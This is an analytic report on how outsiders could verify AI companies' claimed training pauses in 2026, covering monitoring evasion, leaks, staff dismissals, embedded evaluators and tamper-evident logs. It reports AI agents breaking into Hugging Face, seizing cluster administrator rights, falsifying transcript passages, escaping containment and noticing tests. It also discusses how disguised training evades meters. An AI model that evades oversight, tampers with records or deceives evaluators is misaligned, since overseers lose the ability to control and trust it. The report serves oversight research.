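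Disguising training from a probe or a meter can slow it down or require more computing. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulation, the most effective disguise escaped detection in 13 per cent of runs after a full day, and a small training test suggested that training disguised this way would need 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A company that secretly continued training under such monitoring might therefore still slow down.

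Because each method can fail, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six: security features in the chips, network taps, power and other sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a supplement. They also warn that much of the technology is unbuilt or untested, and that determined operators will probably be able to get round the mechanisms on and near the chips until the technology improves.

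Their plans cover the use of thousands of chips over several months, whereas OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. To check a pause that short, the inspector would need equipment in place and a record of normal activity before it began. An inspector who arrived on 26 September, just after the public heard of the pause, would have had five days left before training resumed.

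## Hiring, departures and publications

The engineers who run a training job know whether it has stopped, and some of what they know reaches the public through the jobs a company advertises, the people who leave it and the research it publishes. Outsiders can follow all three without the company's consent. But AI companies hire, lose staff and withhold papers all the time, mostly for reasons unrelated to a capability threshold.

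### What a slowdown should do to hiring

A developer that planned a year of slower progress would need fewer new people for capability research (making models more able), and probably more people to test and secure its existing models. The delays in the table are rough estimates. Staff numbers change later than job adverts because people who have already accepted offers still arrive.

| Kind of work | Change to expect in a long slowdown | Delay | Other causes of the same change |
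|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Fewer adverts, then fewer staff | Weeks for adverts, three to six months for staff | AI agents do more of the work, or money is short |
| Safety | More adverts | Weeks to months | New laws, or a need to replace people who left |
| Security | More adverts | Weeks to months | A break-in, or fear of theft by rivals |
| Sales and customer support | Little at first, then fewer adverts if new products are late | Six months or more | Weak demand |

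Most public figures are totals, which don't show this mix. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year. If it hired at an even pace, a freeze during the 11-day September pause would have meant about 140 fewer hires, or 4 per cent of the new staff. Reuters reported in September 2025 that Anthropic planned to triple its workforce outside the United States and expand fivefold the team that helps customers use its models. Such growth reflects demand for products, and a developer could stop hiring researchers and still double in size by hiring salespeople.

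Job adverts describe the kind of work, so they are more useful than headcount totals, but one advert can lead to twenty hires or none. Job titles are also vague. OpenAI and Anthropic both use "member of technical staff" for people who make models more capable and people who make them safer.

In July 2026, OpenAI further reduced the separation between safety and research by putting its safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed safety under a research leader. After such a merger, a company can move researchers between safety and capability work without advertising a job.

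Hiring becomes a worse guide as AI does more of the research. In January 2026 Sam Altman told developers that OpenAI planned to slow its growth in staff sharply because it expected to do much more with fewer people. The Financial Times report two months later suggests that the company kept hiring anyway, but the plan was a response to faster work. At the 3.1 agent workdays per human workday that OpenAI reported in August, a company could cut its research staff by a fifth, raise agent use by a tenth and still increase its total working time, from 4.1 to about 4.2 workdays for every human workday before the cut. This calculation measures working time, not results, but a fall in research hiring at the research automation threshold could well be more common at companies that are speeding up than at companies that have slowed. Its likelihood ratio would then be below 1, making it evidence against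 a slowdown.

### Who left OpenAI in 2026

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI had lost at least four senior people who worked on safety or ethics. Johannes Heidecke had been head of safety systems since 2024, and his teams tested models for dangerous abilities. Joshua Achiam was chief futurist and had led the Mission Alignment team. Axios also named Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, who left after less than a year.

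Heidecke's and Achiam's exits became public in the second week of July, before outsiders knew of the Hugging Face break-in and more than a month before OpenAI announced a training pause, so neither can have been a response to that announcement. Achiam said he had no specific reason for leaving and could now pursue the same mission outside a leading laboratory. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business press, gives more weight to the events of February, when OpenAI disbanded Achiam's team and moved him to a post with no say over product launches.

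Safety leaders leave often enough that a departure is only weak evidence of a slowdown. 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026) lists eight who have left OpenAI in recent years. If the list is complete and starts in May 2024, when Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, OpenAI has lost about one every three months. At that rate, at least one would leave in about 46 per cent of two-month periods by chance. Even if every slowdown produced a departure within such a period, seeing one would multiply the odds of a slowdown by at most 2.2. The four departures Axios counted in a short time are more than this rate would predict, but Axios included a wider range of jobs, and Heidecke left during a reorganisation.

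Ordinary staff also leave often. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, found in its 2025 *State of Talent Report* that 67 per cent of OpenAI's hires were still there after two years, compared with 80 per cent at Anthropic. OpenAI's figure implies that about 18 per cent leave each year, so a safety group of 100 would lose one or two people a month through normal turnover. In a single week in February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril", but none of the three companies had announced a pause.

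Departures could be evidence for or against a pause, depending on who leaves. If Andrew Freedman of Fathom is right that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, a slowdown helps retain safety staff, and a wave of safety resignations is mild evidence against one. Capability researchers have the opposite incentive, because ambitious engineers whose training run has stopped can move to a rival that is still training models. If several pretraining researchers left for competitors soon after an announced pause, that would therefore support the announcement, although rivals also attract people with money.

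Jacob Coxon does not fit this division neatly. After three years working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic, he left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public letter that drew more than 100 million views within days, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). He warned about the race to build ever more powerful AI. The public had just learned that Anthropic had stopped some training for several weeks, but Coxon, who had worked close to that training, evidently did not think the race was over. Because his warning was about the whole industry, it can't show whether a particular run had stopped.

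### How long many people can keep a secret

A company that announced a pause and secretly carried on would need everyone who saw the training jobs to keep quiet. Suppose 300 employees could tell that the pause was false, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing it in any month. The probability that the secret gets out is

1 − 0.999^(300 × months)

The chance of a leak comes to 14 per cent for a two-week deception and 83 per cent for a six-month one, so the absence of a leak becomes more reassuring as time passes. Someone who gave the announcement a 50 per cent chance of being true would raise that to about 54 per cent after two weeks without a leak and 86 per cent after six months.

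The result depends heavily on how willing people are to talk. If each person's chance of talking is 1 in 10,000 per month, the secret has an 84 per cent chance of lasting six months, and six months of silence raises the observer's confidence only from 50 to about 55 per cent. So a company that frightens its staff makes its own honest announcements harder to believe. Some organisations have kept secrets far better than either figure implies. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes studied three exposed secrets, including the surveillance programme that Edward Snowden revealed. His lowest estimate of the chance of a leak was about 4 in a million per person per year. At that rate, 300 people would almost certainly stay silent for six months.

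AI companies leak more than intelligence agencies do. On 1 September 2026, two days before the release of Astra, The Information published an article about a secret technique behind the model and the security concerns it raised. Eight days later, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI whether two such techniques, "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", would affect oversight of what its agents do and how they reason. Yet no leak seems to have revealed any of the year's pauses, or the October restart, before OpenAI did. With 300 people aware of it and the higher rate of leaking, the restart had about an 80 per cent chance of staying secret for the 22 days until OpenAI announced it, so the lack of a leak about it is unsurprising.

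Research automation would weaken this check too. If agents did most of the work and only 30 people understood what was running, a six-month deception would have an 84 per cent chance of staying secret even at the higher rate. Those 30 would probably also be senior staff with large shareholdings and the most to lose from revealing it.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the day OpenAI resumed training, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside group that OpenAI had asked to examine it. Wang was a programme manager.

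OpenAI said it had dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. It told CBS News that an investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details then or later (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). After the three published a letter on 8 October, OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

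The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and from one another. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) presents them together.

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, in person and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department never acted on her request to remove it.
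- Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, believed that OpenAI had put its commercial interests before safety. The letter described him as careful to take sensitive details out of material before he shared it.

All three denied giving The Information its story about Astra, and they denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. OpenAI did not connect the dismissals with METR, so the only evidence that it fired people for talking to an evaluator is Korbak's statement. Outsiders cannot tell which side is right without the investigation's findings. A company has a legitimate interest in controlling who shares its secrets outside the company, and it may also have good reasons not to discuss former employees in public.

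For outsiders who rely on staff to contradict false statements, the effect on remaining employees matters more than who was right. The three wrote that current employees had become "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to end its work with METR or to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI included METR in its November pilot of evaluators who work inside the company, so it had not ended that work.

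OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in 2024. He said the company had earlier given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security, and that it fired him over a document he had shared with outside researchers. Zvi wrote in *OpenAI #8* that OpenAI appeared to treat raising concerns as a threat.

### Contracts, shares and the law

Departing OpenAI employees once had to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this practice in May 2024, after the practice became public. Ordinary confidentiality agreements remain, and they cover the facts an outsider would want, such as which runs are going and on how many chips. Employees who own shares also still have a financial reason to stay quiet. If an employee with $5 million in company stock exposes a false pause and the share price falls 10% as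 a result, they lose $500,000 as well as their job.

In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

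California's SB 53 has since closed part of that gap. A developer may not punish an employee who reports a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who only runs training jobs might not qualify. It also does not cover conversations with journalists or outside evaluators, the kind at issue in the three dismissed researchers' dispute with OpenAI. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected crime or breach of regulations to the authorities, which would help an engineer if the false announcement was itself illegal.

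Under securities law, the SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, and it forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop staff from contacting it. If a developer told investors about a pause that never happened, an employee who reported this might gain more from the award than they lost in shares.

*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, urged AI whistleblowers to testify on a package of safety bills and asked Coxon to appear on 5 October. The council can hear their testimony, but it can't release them from any contract.

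### The missing papers of 1942

The best-known case of someone drawing a conclusion from scientists stopping publication involved a programme that was growing. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant near Voronezh, went to the university library to see how physicists abroad had responded. As David Holloway recounts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), he found no response and noticed that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission altogether. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb project.

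Flyorov was right. American physicists had agreed in 1940 to hold back papers on fission, and by 1942 their government was preparing to build a bomb. His inference was reasonable because the silence was abrupt. Physicists had published about a hundred papers on fission in 1939. The most prominent researchers then stopped publishing on it, and they could hardly have lost interest in such an important discovery. But the journals would have shown the same gap if those researchers had moved to radar, as many physicists did during the war. Soviet intelligence had separate reports from Britain that uranium research was under way, which made secrecy the more likely explanation.

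A gap in a company's AI research papers may mean that it has paused a line of work and has no new results to publish, or that it has made a breakthrough it doesn't want to publish.

### What AI companies publish now

AI companies were publishing less before any of them announced a pause. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made papers harder to release in order to keep an advantage over rivals. It put a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic and required more colleagues to approve them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune in 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of advanced AI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was suitable to publish.

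The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though some of the fall may be because the 2025 edition used different, harder criteria. The index covers matters such as training data and computing power, but not the number of research papers. Still, developers were generally disclosing less in a period with no known slowdown, so a further drop in disclosure would be poor evidence of one. OpenAI, by contrast, disclosed more in November 2026, when it published its perplexity data.

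Incident reports can directly contradict a claimed pause. If a company describes something its agent did on 25 September, an agent was running that day. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune, but most dated from May or June, before the first pause, so they are little use as a test of the pauses. A later report about an incident in the last ten days of September would be much more useful if it gave the date and the model.

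Outsiders can't count on the company to publish first. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July and OpenAI did so on 21 July, according to a letter to OpenAI from Representative Casar's office. The letter also cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which revealed on 4 August that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions in its tests. Senator Blumenthal's office asked about another case, in which agents had taken over a German website. Researchers who investigated that case thought OpenAI had known about it by June. A fall in the number of published incidents could therefore mean that agents were idle or behaving better, or that the reports were late.

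### Telling silence from secrecy

In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would withhold some research after their models found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers and private messages. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, of 5 December, announced no pause. The companies wrote that they had restricted access to the findings, were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks, and saw no immediate threat to the public.

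If neither company publishes anything on cryptography in 2027, that could mean a pause or secret work on a small or large scale. The signs in the table would help to distinguish a pause from secret work in this or any other field.

| What to look at | If the work has slowed | If the work has become secret |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers who used to publish on the topic | They publish on something else | They stay at the company and publish nothing |
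| Finished results | They still appear, after any embargo | They stay unpublished |
| Job adverts in the field | They stop | They continue, perhaps in vaguer terms |
| The company's explanation | It names the work that stopped and the date | It restricts papers without mentioning any halt |
| Later models | They improve little in that area | They improve in ways that no paper explains |

A company that wants to sell what it has learned has the least control over the last row, but that row may take a year to fill in. Reassigned researchers also need months to produce papers in a new field, and until then outsiders can't tell whether they are keeping their work secret or have nothing to publish yet. For the cryptography work, only the row for the company's explanation has an entry so far. Restricted access without an announced halt suggests that research is continuing out of public view.

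## Statements by outside evaluators

No outside body appears to have confirmed that any of the 2026 pauses took place, kept to its stated scope or ended when the company said it did. Evaluators worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic that summer and autumn, and some were probably there during a pause, but they were studying other questions under agreements that limited what they could examine and publish.

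### On the premises during a pause

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August to study the Hugging Face break-in. If the two-week RL pause began around 20 July, as seems likely, their first visit took place during it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) doesn't assess that pause. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, before it had paused anything, and agreed with the investigators to leave out its planned remedies. Checking the claims in OpenAI's incident report was also out of scope.

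The investigators learned of one halt. They couldn't use the unreleased model that ran about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, and OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. METR attributed this statement to OpenAI, but a hurried reader could mistake it for an independent finding because it appears in an evaluator's report.

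No evaluator is known to have witnessed the September pause either. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) drew on OpenAI's incident report, in which the company attributed the escape to a gap in the filter for internet address lookups. Condon reports that OpenAI expected to "hit pause" again, so the company has a reason to arrange for a witness in advance.

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, which may have overlapped with the company's partial pause. But METR was measuring how fast Anthropic's models had improved over a year, and its main estimate can't confirm a halt of a few weeks.

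### Tests of a finished model

Until 2026, most outside evaluators tested nearly finished models over the internet, shortly before release. Such a test shows what the model can do and proves that it existed on that date. For example, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26 June 2026, so OpenAI had the model at least 13 days before the main release. The evaluation gives no information about the training of the model's successor.

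The tests can also be very short. Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of Astra, according to its paper *A Science of Scheming*. The model falsified data labels in 0.17 per cent of runs, against 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it remarked in 41 to 51 per cent of samples that it might be in a test, and Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

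Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests would miss most training pauses for the same reason.

A tester who did notice something might not have been free to report it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with testers at the time. Testers needed written approval to publish anything, and had to treat unreleased models, their outputs and the terms of the agreement as confidential. If a tester had received two versions of a supposedly paused model and found the later one more capable, OpenAI could have blocked publication.

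### What government institutes can add

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute also test models in cooperation with developers. Neither appears to have published confirmation of a pause. In August, the British institute disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned actions in its own tests, which shows that it is willing to publish awkward findings. But a test on its own computers can't show what OpenAI is training.

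An institute could still be useful by checking a pause privately. A developer might show a government training records that it wouldn't show to an evaluator that publishes reports, and ministers could then decide whether to rely on the pause. The public would have to trust the institute's word, and the institute would need enough expert staff to check the records. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* called government evals broken in its title and reported that CAISI was about to get a new director.

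The law may eventually make outside checks less voluntary. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. If a developer had promised in its framework to halt at a threshold, the auditor might have to find out whether it did. The developer couldn't withdraw from the audit halfway through, but an annual audit would be too slow to help anyone respond to an 11-day pause.

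### Measuring pace from the inside

METR has twice had access to better evidence of how fast companies are moving. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and private information on the pace of progress for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR examined each company as a whole, whether or not the company was about to release anything, and designed the exercise to be repeatable. If METR tested each company's best internal model twice, six months apart, it could measure progress that the company had kept from the public.

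A single round of assessment shows only where a company stands at the time. The assessment window closed on 16 March, months before the pauses, so the results could at most serve as a baseline. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

The companies could also leave the May exercise without telling the public, as long as they did so before approving the use of their private information. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced this design, and that it had set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions. It did not need the companies' approval to publish the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements.

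METR's assessment of Anthropic examined pace more closely. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

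METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it.

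These figures cover roughly the same year as Anthropic's summer pause. Suppose the pause had stopped all progress for three weeks. The rate in the other 49 weeks would then have been

1.9 × 52 ÷ 49 ≈ 2.0

A complete three-week halt would have lowered the measured rate from 2.0 to 1.9, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty. Anthropic could truthfully say that it had paused some training, and AP (2026) could accurately report in November that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

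METR has also questioned Anthropic's judgement of whether it has reached a threshold, which matters because a developer's promise applies only once it thinks it has crossed one. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

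In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) applied METR's findings to Anthropic's current definition of dramatic acceleration. The definition requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. In its stock market filing that week, Anthropic came close to saying it had crossed the threshold but did not say so.

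### The embedded assessments of November 2026

An embedded assessor works inside a developer with agreed access to its models, records and staff. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. Charnock and colleagues date the first such assessment of an AI developer's internal systems to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. They mention that embedded assessors could in future check pacing commitments.

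On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors. None is assigned to confirm a pause, but some will see records that could help show when a pause took place.

| Assessor | What it will study | Records that might also date a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Training checkpoints (saved copies of a model), and records of changes to training |
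| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Transcripts of earlier training and evaluation runs, and safety-case documents |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date | Checkpoints, training attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models, to help monitor and correct training | Possibly the training runs it helps to monitor |

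Six people from Apollo Research will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will publish what it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed.

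METR's assignment is the most relevant to pace. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise that METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run. If a run normally saves a checkpoint every 12 hours, an 11-day pause should leave about 22 missing. METR may be studying the run that OpenAI put on hold in August and restarted on the 28th. If so, the checkpoint dates could establish whether the hold interrupted training or only postponed its start, but not what was happening in OpenAI's other runs.

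Goodfire, by contrast, will write its findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it also plans to publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned the idea down.

### Redactions and conversations with staff

The new terms are less restrictive than OpenAI's 2025 contracts. Apollo Research plans to publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control, with a similar exception for non-public information.

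The date a training run resumes is non-public information until the company announces it. Suppose an assessor had been ready on 10 October to report that OpenAI was training again. OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, so under these terms it could have asked the assessor to remove that statement. The assessor might have been able to say that a redaction had limited the report, but probably not that the pause had ended.

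Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use, though it will have access to at least one of them. A training pause usually concerns models the public can't yet use, so this ban could cover a finding that OpenAI had kept training one. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the public would depend on the committee to act on them.

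Under a separate rule, Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a supposedly paused run was still going, Apollo Research would have to find proof, such as a checkpoint dated during the pause, or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions.

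The rule protects against honest mistakes, since an engineer may confuse two runs or not know that a job was exempt. But it also lets the company decide whether to confirm the testimony most likely to contradict it. If the company attested falsely, it would at least be making a formal statement, which carries more legal risk than silence.

### The pledges and the critics

In September 2026 Dario Amodei said Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe this as a commitment to an ongoing arrangement. Sam Altman followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI.

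Transluce, an assessor in the November pilot, wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's, so the pilot falls short of that promise. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors, but noted that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He feared that OpenAI was retreating from that stronger promise and hoped the pilot would be a step toward keeping it.

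Anthropic let METR see more evidence about Anthropic's pace in one assessment than OpenAI is known to have shown anyone. But METR spent eleven weeks there, starting before Amodei's pledge and finishing in October, so this was not the continuing presence he promised. Lorica noted that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected to the narrow scope of OpenAI's pilot. She said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Staff may be especially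 wary of such a conversation after OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in October.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

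For checking a pause, the critics' point about unapproved employees is stronger than their point about Slack. An assessor with a complete record of training jobs wouldn't need the staff's messages. But someone has to be able to tell the assessor if the record is incomplete, and a company hiding a training run has no reason to approve that person in advance.

### What a statement confirming a pause would need

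Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify specific claims by the developer. This method works well for a pause if the company words its claim precisely. An evaluator could then publish a statement such as this invented one: "From 20 September to 1 October, the company ran no training on the five models listed below. Staff used two of them for research throughout." The second sentence would matter most at the research automation threshold, because automated research can continue while training is halted.

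The table sets out what the evaluator would need in order to sign such a statement, and how close recent assessments have come.

| Requirement | What it guards against | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A list of all runs, including those outside the pause | The company moves the work to a job that the evaluator never sees | METR's access to one large RL run at OpenAI |
| Logs of computing use, by job and by model | The company stops a run in name but keeps its chips training | METR's review of training computation at Anthropic |
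| Interviews with staff whom the evaluator chooses | The list or the logs leave something out | About 15 interviews at Anthropic, and conversations with nine researchers at OpenAI |
| A date range that starts before the pause and ends after it | The company rushes work through beforehand or restarts early | OpenAI's choice of dates for the August investigation |
| Freedom to publish a negative finding | The public hears only about pauses that pass | METR's published disagreements with Anthropic |

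A log of chip use that also covered the days before and after the pause would help to show whether the company had delayed the work or only rescheduled it. If a company normally gives a project 1,000 chips, doubles that for the 11 days before an 11-day pause and then stops, the project uses as many chip-days over the 22 days as it would have without the pause, but a log of the pause alone would show a complete halt.

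An evaluator's freedom to publish also affects how strongly a favourable statement supports a company's claim to have paused. Suppose an evaluator confirms 90 per cent of real pauses and mistakenly confirms 5 per cent of false ones. A confirmation is then 18 times as likely if the pause is real as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 18). If the company can quietly approach three evaluators, whose errors are independent, and let only a favourable one publish, a false pause would be confirmed about 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³), and the ratio would fall to about 7. The company could avoid the suspicion that it had done this by naming one evaluator at the start of the pause and agreeing to a publication date.

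That date would have to be early. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every quarter, but a reader could wait almost three months to learn about an 11-day pause. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI's principles for assessors also give companies time to fix problems before publication. This makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but a false claim about a pause should be corrected quickly. The evaluator could publish a one-page statement within days and the supporting report later.

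In the same principles, OpenAI says it wants assessors to ask whether its teams followed the conditions of a safety case. If OpenAI wrote the conditions for restarting a run into its safety case, assessors could check those in the same review.

Even a well-designed check depends partly on the developer's honesty. METR warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that its practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. In recommendations summarised by The Decoder, METR also acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months. Checking a pause should be quicker if the records already exist, because evaluators need to establish only what ran and when.

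### Whether Control Room could supply the records

OpenAI has a central system called Control Room for tracking and stopping workloads, the jobs that run on its chips. Control Room could probably supply much of the list of jobs and their start and stop times. If it also records which model each job used, how many chips the job occupied and who started it, an evaluator could separate training from internal research use.

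The evaluator would have to establish that the system covers every job. METR reported in October that some of OpenAI's RL runs had gone unmonitored, so a list drawn from one internal system could have gaps that nobody intended. One way to find them is to pick chips at random, at random moments, and ask which listed job each is running. If unlisted jobs occupied 2 per cent of the chips, 150 checks would find at least one with a probability of

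1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95

The chips would have to include those OpenAI rents from cloud companies, and the evaluator would need a way to confirm what each chip was doing without relying on Control Room.

A record of a halt order doesn't prove that the halt happened. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed in the September incident. Even with OpenAI's newer 35-second cut-off, an evaluator should compare the time of each order with the time the chips stopped.

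Both the company and its AI agents might alter the logs. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained administrator rights on the cluster that held their message board. METR considered it unlikely that they had materially changed the board's records but couldn't rule it out. It also estimated that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined contained small falsified passages. Control Room's records would need to be stored where the agents could not reach them.

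OpenAI could make later changes to its records detectable by giving an evaluator a short digital fingerprint of each day's log. Any edit to the log would change its fingerprint, but the evaluator could not reconstruct the log from the fingerprint. The company could then not alter a log unnoticed once someone asked about it, though the fingerprints would not expose entries that were false from the start. If OpenAI already provided fingerprints routinely, an evaluator who arrived after an 11-day pause had ended could still check what the company had recorded at the time.
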